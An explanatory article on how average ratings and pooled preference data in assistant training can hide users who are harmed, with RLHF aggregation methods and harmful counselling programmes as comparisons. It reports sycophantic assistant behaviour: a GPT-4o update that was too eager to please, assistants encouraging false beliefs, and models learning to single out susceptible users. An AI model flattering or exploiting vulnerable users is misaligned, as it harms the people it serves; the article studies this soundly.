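# Detecting subgroups harmed by assistant behaviour that helps users on average

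## How assistants are judged by average ratings, and what subgroup harm means

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. People use assistants for work, advice and company, and developers keep changing them after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to one ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. To judge whether a change is an improvement, developers rely heavily on averages, such as the share of replies that users liked or the share of users who came back. Subgroup harm occurs when a change benefits users on the whole but harms some of them, so an average can rise while a small number of people end up much worse off. The people at risk may include someone in a psychotic episode or a teenager with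 few friends, and some of them may like the new version very much.

### Training an assistant on human judgements

After its initial training, a language model can only continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes one such model's output. Given the opening of a sentence about the president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

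Developers turn such a model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, they train the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Second, they collect human judgements, usually by showing a person two replies to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these to train a second model, called the reward model. Third, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

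The reward model scores replies in place of human raters, who could never read every reply used in training. Developers fit it to score the replies people chose above the ones they rejected. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a high reward means that the majority of people think the reply is good. A majority can still leave out many people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes everyone's choices reflect one true scale of quality, apart from noise. If raters want different things, the fitted scores are a compromise that nobody openly chose.

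Companies now combine RLHF with training on tasks with checkable answers and on synthetic data written to match a specification, though human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and the weight on each affects how the resulting assistant behaves. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

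### Ratings, choices and return visits

Many of the judgements in RLHF come from paid annotators who follow guidelines. Users also give their own verdicts on replies or conversations, called user ratings, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Some assistants also show users two replies side by side and ask them to pick one, and every company can log whether a user comes back.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used signals of this kind directly in training. Users of its chatbot could give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its score alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with return visits. When the share of hearts on a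 user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations between two signs of satisfaction, neither of which measures how the user is doing.

The same project shows that training on a user signal can produce behaviour the designers didn't want. People tend to send hearts at the end of a chat, so training on hearts made the model more likely to end chats. In the version that weighted hearts most heavily, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

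In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. The company said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment, and admitted that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Return visits are a poor guide to such failures because people who have become dependent on an assistant return every day, as do people who get real help from it. Someone who stops may have solved their problem or may have given up in distress.

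### How an A/B test informs a release

Before a release, OpenAI tests a candidate model with automated evaluations, hands-on use by staff and safety checks. If the results look good, it runs an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which a small number of users get the new version and others keep the old one. The company then compares aggregate figures for thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Gains on these figures are the usual reason to release a model, and they decided the release of the April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and has since committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B figures look good.

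Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of Meta's chatbot and compared the rates of hearts over about a million prompts per version. The rate rose from 0.1% with the baseline version to 0.128% with the version that weighted hearts most heavily, a 28% gain. That version did 16% worse on the team's own helpfulness score.

This calculation counts prompts and treats each one as independent, so a person who sends a hundred messages counts a hundred times as much as a person who sends one. The total also doesn't show who gained. Han and colleagues did split the result by type of conversation, and found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. An isolated or distressed person has a lot at stake in such conversations, but the team measured them only by counting hearts.

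### The result a person would have had otherwise

A change harmed someone if they fared worse with it than they would have without it. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. At most one of them can ever be observed, as Imbens and Rubin's chapter *Causality* explains, because a person either gets the treatment or does not. In an example from Van Buuren's *Problem of causal inference*, Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody following her case would learn this. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference.

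For a chatbot, Y(1) might be a user's mood after three months with the new version, and Y(0) their mood after three months with the old one. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), which no one can observe. An experiment can estimate the mean of this difference over all users, called the average treatment effect. When users are assigned to versions at random, the two groups are alike on average, so the difference in their average mood estimates the average treatment effect.

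A user is harmed if their outcome with the new version, Y(1), is worse than it would have been with the old one, Y(0). Getting worse during a test is not enough to show harm, since a user with depression might have worsened just as fast on the old version. Harm caused by something intended to help is called iatrogenic harm, a term from medicine.

What Y measures therefore matters a great deal. A/B tests of assistants usually use ratings or usage. A welfare outcome measures how a person is doing, such as their symptoms, sleep or social contact, separately from their rating of the assistant. Ratings can favour one assistant while a welfare outcome favours another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with either a sycophantic assistant, which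 affirms the user's views, or a neutral one. The sycophantic group found the conversations more helpful but reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The gap is small, and the researchers detected no change in the time people spent with others.

Ratings can also understate how much a change helps. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) randomised 297 workers to a plain writing assistant or to one that first made them spell out their goals and break down the task. The second group wrote better briefs but rated the assistant as less helpful. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of gratitude writing, found no significant association between how often people liked the AI's prompts and the change in their life satisfaction.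 This is weak evidence of no link, because only 110 people rated any prompts and they liked nearly all the prompts they rated.

### A worked example with 1,000 users

Suppose a new version of an assistant raises the welfare of 980 users by 0.1 points each, a slight improvement, and lowers that of 20 others by 2 points each, a serious loss. The gains total 98 points and the losses 40, so the average treatment effect across the 1,000 users is +0.058, although 2% of them are badly hurt. Each of the 20 would have to lose 4.9 points before the average fell to zero. A version that raised every user's welfare by 0.058 points would have the same average effect, so a developer who knows only the average cannot tell the two versions apart.

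The 2% is an assumption for this example, but even a small share of a large product's users can be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in 2025, and 2% of that is 10 million.

The 20 are easier to find if they have something in common. A subgroup is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as being under 18 or having a history of psychosis. A moderator is a characteristic measured before treatment that predicts the size or direction of the treatment's effect. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, which takes its definitions from Kraemer and colleagues, distinguishes moderators from predictors, which are associated with a better or worse outcome whatever the treatment. Loneliness may predict low mood with any version of an assistant, but it is a moderator only if the new version changes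 lonely users' mood by a different amount from everyone else's. *Systematic Review on Mentalization as Key Factor in Psychotherapy* notes that moderators can be associated with differences in an effect's direction as well as its size, and the 20 differ from the 980 in direction. Comparing subgroups will not identify the 20 if nobody recorded the characteristic that sets them apart, or if each of them was harmed for a different reason.

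### Harmed users who object, approve or stay silent

Suppose the developer asks the same 1,000 users which version they prefer, and 70% of the 980 who gained choose the new one. The harmed users may object and be outvoted, approve of the new version, or say nothing.

| Case | What the 20 harmed users do | Vote for the new version | What could reveal the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted | Choose the old version | 68.6% | Ratings split by user or subgroup |
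| Satisfied | Choose the new version | 70.6% | A welfare outcome |
| Silent | Give no rating, or leave | 70.0% | Following up people who did not rate or who left |

The new version wins easily every time, and the behaviour of the harmed users moves the result by two points at most.

Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings of Claude conversations that contained signs of actual damage. The thumbs-up rate was well below usual when users had acted on Claude's advice or drafts, which they often said they regretted. The rate was above usual when users had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement, such as that there was a conspiracy against them. Most users in this second group expressed no regret, and some thanked Claude. Both kinds of conversation were very rare, and the researchers relied on signs in the text without checking what happened to the users afterwards.

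Most messages get no rating. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, 20 harmed users who sent 50 messages each would leave one heart between them. Sharma and colleagues also caution that rated conversations differ from Claude's general traffic, so users who rate cannot be assumed to represent those who don't.

A method that uses only ratings can therefore find harmed users who give bad ratings but are outvoted, provided the developer records who gave each rating. Pooled preference data combines ratings or comparisons from many people without regard to who gave them, so a harmed user's thumbs down looks like any other complaint. Splitting the ratings by subgroup doesn't help find satisfied users who are being harmed, and it may mislead, because their subgroup will appear to be doing well. Silent users leave no ratings to split. Usage records may show that they left, but those records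 also include people who left because they were bored. People also move between these groups. Someone who gives a thumbs up in the first week and regrets using the assistant by the sixth will stay in the data as a satisfied user unless somebody asks again.

### Who counts as vulnerable

A vulnerable user is one whose condition or circumstances make a given assistant behaviour more likely to harm them. Psychosis, suicidal thoughts, isolation and youth are obvious examples, but there are many others. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated classifier over 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. The users in these conversations wrote about bereavement, medical emergencies, abuse, court cases, caring for relatives, debt and losing housing, often several at once. The figure counts conversations rather than people and reflects only what users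 chose to disclose.

Many of these troubles pass. A court case ends and grief usually eases, while a user who was well when they opened an account may later lose a partner. A list of diagnoses made at sign-up would miss that user and keep flagging others long after they had recovered.

Vulnerability also depends on what the assistant does. Ready agreement is a hazard for someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them, but the same person might not be harmed by an assistant that merely writes longer answers. Someone who feels deeply ashamed could find that agreement comforting and do badly if the developer made the assistant blunter. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts about ChatGPT, includes conflicting accounts. One person saw people grow isolated because the chatbot kept endorsing their withdrawal from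 friends, while another post credits validation by AI with real gains in a woman's mental health. Both are unverified anecdotes, but if both are accurate, making ChatGPT either more or less validating would put someone at risk.

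## What pooled preference data cannot show

Before running a new study, a developer could look for harmed users in its existing preference data. Most of this data consists of votes between two replies, which a formula turns into scores. The scores leave out some of what raters know about their own interests, and some harm isn't reflected in the votes.

### How votes become scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each reply gets a score u, and the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b is

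P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The chance that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. In training, the developer starts with the votes and looks for the scores that make them most likely. If a reply wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival, its fitted lead is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

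If all raters are assumed to share one preference scale, a 90% win rate means that each rater would choose the reply nine times in ten. But the same votes could come from a population in which 90% of people always choose it and 10% never do.

### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its customers are from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the assistant mention the grant less, a small gain for most students but a serious loss for those who need the money.

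The paper's main theorem is that, in such cases, standard preference learning with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs ranks replies by Borda count. This voting rule scores each reply by the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another reply. It is one of many ways to combine votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an election with 23 voters and three options in which Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs each produce a different winner.

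*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how Borda count handles strong preferences. In the example, three equally common types of user assign values to summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

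If everyone votes for the summary they value more, the medium summary beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it has the highest Borda count even though its average value is the lowest. With a medium summary instead of a long one, type A loses 3 points and type C gains 1, but each type has one vote.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a mathematical identity to explain why intensity is lost. Borda count ranks the replies by the value each person puts on them, then averages the ranks across people. A reply at the bottom of someone's ranking can fall no further, however much damage it does. If raters choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their votes partly reflect intensity, because people choose more consistently when more is at stake. But this effect soon levels off. A rater for whom a reply is worse by 2 points votes for it 12% of the time, and one for whom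 it is worse by 20 points practically never does, so a tenfold increase in harm shifts the rater's vote by only 12 percentage points.

A ranking learned from pooled preferences can match the ranking by average utility, meaning the average value people put on each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply. A reply that is bad for one particular group breaks this condition. They also showed that, in general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

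The average utility lost by relying on pooled preferences depends on the population. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. The parameter β measures how reliably users pick the reply they value more. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. If β is 5, for example, every method has some population for which the best choice gives about 2.5 times the average utility of the method's choice. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β.

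Borda count also depends on which replies the developer compares. Shirali and colleagues estimated values for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. With the same people and preferences, they could reorder the Borda ranking for 306 questions and change the winner for 136 by changing how often each option appeared in comparisons.

### A reply that pleases 90% and harms 10%

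Suppose that, compared with a plain reply, a warm reply raises welfare by 1 point for 90% of raters and lowers it by 20 points for the other 10%. If everyone votes in their own interest, the warm reply gets 90% of the votes, and its learned score is higher than the plain reply's by ln 9, or about 2.2. But the warm reply changes mean welfare by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points.

In this case mean welfare also falls, so a developer who measured it would see a problem without looking at any subgroup. The votes still favour the behaviour, and they would be the same if the 10% lost only 2 points each, in which case mean welfare would rise by 0.7. Mean welfare falls only if the harmed users lose more than 9 points each, and the votes don't show whether they do.

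Reinforcement learning then changes the assistant for everyone. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises moving too far from the original model. Shirali and colleagues set out the solution, which multiplies a reply's original odds by exp(score lead / penalty strength). If two replies start out equally likely and the warm one leads by ln 9 (about 2.2), a penalty strength of 1 makes the odds 9 to 1 in its favour, and a strength of 0.5 makes them 81 to 1. The harmed users get the warm reply as often as anyone else.

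The harmed 10% may also vote for the warm reply, either because they enjoy it or because the damage appears only weeks later. If half of them do, the warm reply's share of the vote rises to 95% and its lead to 2.9. If all of them do, it wins every comparison, and its fitted lead grows without limit unless the developer adds a penalty on large scores. In both cases, mean welfare still falls by 1.1.

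The data contains no disagreement to detect. A population in which the warm reply helped everyone would produce exactly the same votes, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same result for both populations. Recruiting more raters or recording their names wouldn't help.

### Who the raters are and what the datasets record

Pooled preference data covers only the people who gave ratings, so it may leave out the users who are harmed. Lambert lists the make-up of the paid workforces behind the most popular models as an open question. Conitzer and colleagues list the channels that earlier projects used to recruit raters, including Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely crowd workers from white ethnic backgrounds. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized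 Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) finds that current datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people.

These descriptions cover ethnicity, language and education, but not mental health or isolation. If one person in 300 were vulnerable to some behaviour, even a random pool of 100 raters would include no vulnerable people about 72% of the time. Paid annotators also often judge replies to someone else's message, so they can assess whether a reply seems kind or accurate, but they don't experience its effects.

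Preference datasets also record little about the raters. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), RLHF datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate replies, a label for the preferred one and often a timestamp. Some include rater IDs, but not reliably, and many lack detailed logs of how tasks reached raters. Without an ID, a developer cannot tell whether two votes came from the same person, and an ID alone wouldn't show whether that person was unwell or became unwell later.

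### Repeated votes, response times and richer answers

Some remedies change what data developers collect. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous votes need supplementing because an even split could come from raters who each choose at random, from two camps with fixed views, or from people with no preference whom the form forced to choose. Offering a "no preference" option identifies the last group. To separate fixed views from random choice, the developer asks the same people twice, then compares how often raters contradict themselves with how often they disagree with each other.

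Suppose a warm reply harms 10% of users, who always vote against it, while everyone else always votes for it. Two randomly chosen raters then disagree 18% of the time, but no rater changes their vote when asked again. If every rater instead had a 90% chance of choosing the warm reply on each vote, two raters would still disagree 18% of the time, and a single rater's two votes would differ equally often. Repeated votes from the same raters can therefore show that a lasting minority exists. Repeated votes cannot reveal the harm if the harmed users also vote for the warm reply, because the votes are then all the same, as they would be for a harmless reply that everyone prefers.

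The calculation assumes that a rater's two answers are linked only by the rater's underlying preference. A rater who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a fixed view. Repeated votes are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point to a dataset from the public comparison site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. To rank models by average utility, they need several votes from the same user on the same task and pair of models. The number needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models.

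Discarding inconsistent raters is a common way to reduce noise, but it can change the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take inconsistency as a sign that many answers don't express real preferences. But if people answer erratically when they are distressed, the same filter could remove some of the people a developer most needs to hear from.

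Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. In their model, a rater gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and reaches it sooner when the preference is strong. Weighting votes by speed can recover the average preference, even from anonymous raters who each vote once. This could correct the 90/10 result if the harmed 10% rejected the warm reply very quickly. However, the method assumes that all raters have the same threshold, so it would treat a habitually slow rater as nearly indifferent. The team tested it on simulated data and on choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times. The method could also make matters worse when harmed users approve of the warm reply, because someone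 who chose it at once would count as having gained a great deal.

Raters could also express degrees of preference, as in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), where they spread probabilities over the replies. Suppose the 90% give the warm reply a probability of 60% and the harmed 10% give it zero. The simple average is 54%, so the warm reply still wins, but narrowly enough to prompt a closer look. Park and colleagues also design payments that discourage raters from exaggerating to sway the result. These payments don't help detect harm to users who are satisfied with the reply, because those users already report their preferences honestly.

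### Modelling the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, that works on ordinary anonymous votes. The reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that raters judge the reply by different standards. The statistic r² estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves rather than from hidden context.

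"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tested its method on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons favoured the more helpful reply and half the less harmful one. The model was not told which was which. A lower r² suggests that such hidden differences affect the preferences more. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The mixture was detectable, but a developer would need something to compare the figure with, because another version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone.

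The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful output. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these prompts. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. This cautious rule is the part that matters for subgroup harm because it gives weight to a reply's worst plausible score.

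The developer would need comparisons with many other replies, as well as votes between the warm and plain ones, because a 90% win rate fits a small lead with narrow ranges and a large lead with wide ones equally well. If 90% of raters placed the warm reply near the top and 10% placed it at the bottom, its range could be wide enough for the cautious rule to reject it, but the range would not show who the 10% were. If those raters had voted for the warm reply along with everyone else, its range would be narrow and even the cautious rule would choose it.

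### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups have different preferences, a model trained on a single reward must fall short of the best model for at least one group. The lower bound on this shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the raters and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The bound is therefore largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

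The method first groups raters by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best fits their votes, refitting each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the assistant to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with raters simulated by GPT-4, using three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences. For one pair, a single reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy when the groups were equal in size. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than chance. The table shows the share of comparisons that each trained assistant won against the untrained model, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 column.

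| Pair and group | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| First pair, B | 52.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| Second pair, A | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Second pair, B | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, A | 55.9% | 56.0% | 57.8% |
| Third pair, B | 52.6% | 45.0% | 55.6% |

When a single reward model learns from lopsided data, the minority does worse than with no training. MaxMin avoids this without obviously harming the majority, but this comparison overstates its advantage. The paper describes the sorting step as starting from two equal groups, so the 1:1 column is the fairer baseline, and MaxMin's gains over it are smaller. Each test also used only 50 prompts, so chance could account for differences of several points.

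Shirali and colleagues object to the worst-off rule itself, because a developer can infer only the differences between scores from votes, not their absolute level. The developer could add 5 points to every score for one group without changing the fit to its votes, and that group might no longer count as worst off. Suppose the 90% and the 10% prefer opposite replies, and each group scores its preferred reply 2 points higher than the other. If the plain reply counts as zero for both groups, the rule picks the plain reply. If each group's scores average zero, it picks an even mixture of the warm and plain replies. An average across groups doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's scores raises every reply's average by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might still give disadvantaged people extra weight.

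With rater IDs and enough votes per person, MaxMin could find the 10% when they vote against the warm reply, and would probably give them some protection. If they approve of it, their votes match everyone else's, so the sorting step can't separate them, and the group that the votes identify as worst off still likes the warm reply.

### Separate reward models and personalised assistants

Park and colleagues avoid combining preferences by fitting a separate reward model for each person, using features learned from everyone's votes, or for each cluster of similar people when individuals have cast too few votes. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested the clustered approach on 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Separate reward models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed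 the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Each group had 20 of the 60 raters, so the experiment doesn't show whether clustering would find a group that makes up 10% of raters, let alone 2%.

Gârbacea argues that assistants should learn each user's preferences instead of pooled ones. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on pooled preferences will serve the 60%. In Gârbacea's view, general satisfaction with current assistants doesn't show that pooling is better, because satisfied users have never tried a personalised assistant.

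Whether this helps in the 90/10 case depends on how people vote. The table compares giving everyone the majority's choice with giving each user the reply they vote for. The plain reply counts as zero, and the warm reply scores −20 for each user in the 10% in every row. For each user in the 90%, the warm reply scores 1 in the first two rows, as before. In the last row it doesn't benefit them, and they prefer the plain reply.

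| Votes | Mean welfare, pooled | Mean welfare, personalised |
|---|---|---|
| 90% choose warm, harmed 10% choose plain | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Everyone chooses warm | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 90% choose plain, harmed 10% choose warm | 0 | −2.0 |

Personalisation helps the outvoted users in the first row and changes nothing in the second. In the last row it harms the 10% by giving them the reply they prefer. Pooling would have prevented this harm, because everyone would have received the plain reply that the majority prefers. A user drawn to constant agreement could be in this position if most people find such agreement tiresome. A personalised assistant might also keep learning from that user's approval and become even warmer. In experiments with simulated users, models have learned to single out the susceptible ones.

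Gârbacea warns that personalised systems could exploit emotional vulnerabilities or lock people into their current values, and proposes bounded personalisation, which keeps factual accuracy and safety-critical information the same for everyone. Gârbacea lists style and tone as clearly appropriate to personalise, and vulnerable populations as a case that needs safeguards. A warm reply to someone in a psychotic episode falls into both categories. To apply the safeguard, the developer would have to know that the user was vulnerable, but might have only that user's approving votes as evidence.

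## Psychosocial programmes that harmed some of the people they were meant to help

When users vote for assistant behaviour that harms them, their votes don't reveal the harm, so developers need another way to detect it. Psychologists and criminologists have faced this problem for decades with psychosocial programmes, which try to improve people's lives through counselling, teaching or companionship rather than drugs. Trials have found that some of these programmes left participants worse off, even when the participants liked them, though not all of these findings have held up.

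### The Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, founded the Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of crime. Cabot was sure this kind of mentoring worked but had no evidence for it, as Geoff Sayre-McCord, the son of a later director, says in the interview *When Helping Hurts*.

Welsh, Zane and colleagues describe the study as the first randomised experiment in criminology (*Cohort Profile*, 2022). Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities. The study included roughly equal numbers of "difficult" and "average" boys so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists matched 650 boys into 325 pairs on 142 characteristics, including health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss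 then decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor.

Counsellors visited the treated boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reports that over half of these boys also had tutoring, over 100 had medical or psychiatric attention, and a quarter went to summer camp. The control boys only supplied information about themselves. In 1942 wartime shortages forced the organisers to cut the study to 253 pairs, each with one treated boy and one control boy, and they dropped both boys in a pair together.

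At first the programme seemed to make no difference, because chance could easily explain the gaps between treated participants and controls at two follow-ups. Three years after the programme ended, 96 treated boys and 92 controls from the original 325 pairs had appeared in court. Eight years later, 107 treated men and 95 controls from the remaining 253 pairs had been convicted of a serious crime.

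McCord traced 494 of the 506 men in the late 1970s, when they were around 47. The treated men had done worse on several measures. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness or a stress-related condition such as heart trouble. They had less prestigious jobs and found them less satisfying, and more of them had died before 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the treated men were more likely to have a second.

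The treated men's opinions did not reveal this. About two-thirds felt that the project had improved their lives, and most remembered their counsellors fondly, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). Anyone who had judged the programme by asking its participants would probably have expanded it. McCord had records for nearly everyone but sought interviews or questionnaire answers from only 343 men across both groups.

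McCord tested several explanations for the harm. The data gave some support to the idea that the counsellors had raised expectations that adult life then disappointed. McCord later put more weight on the summer camps, where boys had plenty of unstructured time to encourage one another's bad behaviour. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had gone to camp. But counsellors chose which boys to send, and may have chosen those already heading for trouble.

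The evidence of harm is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. Welsh and colleagues (2022) cite a count in which the control boys started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 background measures. For example, 31% of the treated boys lived with their mother but not their father, against 23% of the controls. The finding about second convictions compares only men who already had one, and the coin toss did not make those two groups alike. McCord also examined many outcomes, which made it more likely that some would differ by chance.

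The evidence for early deaths in particular looks less convincing after a longer follow-up. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, searched death records up to 2017, by which time 446 of the men had died. Before the age of 40, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died. In the matched-pairs analysis, the treated men's risk of dying by that age was 1.15 times the controls' risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.43. Over the whole period their death rate was 1.18 times as high, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The researchers concluded that the earlier harm had not persisted. But both intervals are consistent with substantially higher mortality among the treated men as well as with no difference, so the follow-up neither confirms the harm nor rules it out.

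### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programmes took adolescents at risk of crime into prisons to frighten them into behaving. They began in New Jersey in the early 1970s and spread after a widely publicised documentary in 1979. *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (Lilienfeld, 2007) describes a 1982 randomised trial in which adolescents who went through the original programme had more arrests than those who did not. A 2003 review by Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Buehler combined seven randomised or similar studies and found that such programmes raised the odds of offending by 60 to 70%.

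If 20% of a group would have offended anyway, odds 1.6 to 1.7 times as high would raise the figure to 29% or 30%, which is nine or ten extra offenders for every 100 adolescents sent to visit a prison. This is a net increase, so the visits may still have frightened some adolescents away from crime.

The harm was easier to find here than in the Cambridge–Somerville study because it affected the outcome the programme was meant to improve. The police record arrests regardless of what the adolescents thought of the visit. The cause of the harm is less clear. Lilienfeld mentions imitation of bad behaviour as one way treatments in general can do harm. This might explain the harm from a programme that introduces teenagers to convicts, but a difference in arrests cannot confirm it.

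### Single-session debriefing after trauma

In psychological debriefing, survivors of a traumatic event talk through what happened and how they felt, usually in one session soon afterwards. Debriefing is meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance of reminders and hyperarousal (being constantly on edge). It became a large business. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one Atlanta firm sent counsellors to 200 companies in New York.

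Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, studied 106 patients admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. They randomly assigned patients to either no debriefing or a one-hour debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident. In the debriefing, a research worker went over the accident with the patient in detail, encouraged emotional expression and stressed the value of talking about it. The team reassessed 61 of the patients three years later.

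Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups overall (P = 0.16). The team then divided the patients by their scores on a questionnaire about intrusive memories and avoidance, which they had completed in hospital. Among low scorers, debriefing made no difference. High scorers who were not debriefed recovered until they had about as few symptoms as the low scorers, but those who were debriefed still had symptoms three years later, a gap that had already appeared at four months. If debriefing had the same effect on high and low scorers, a contrast at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (P = 0.043).

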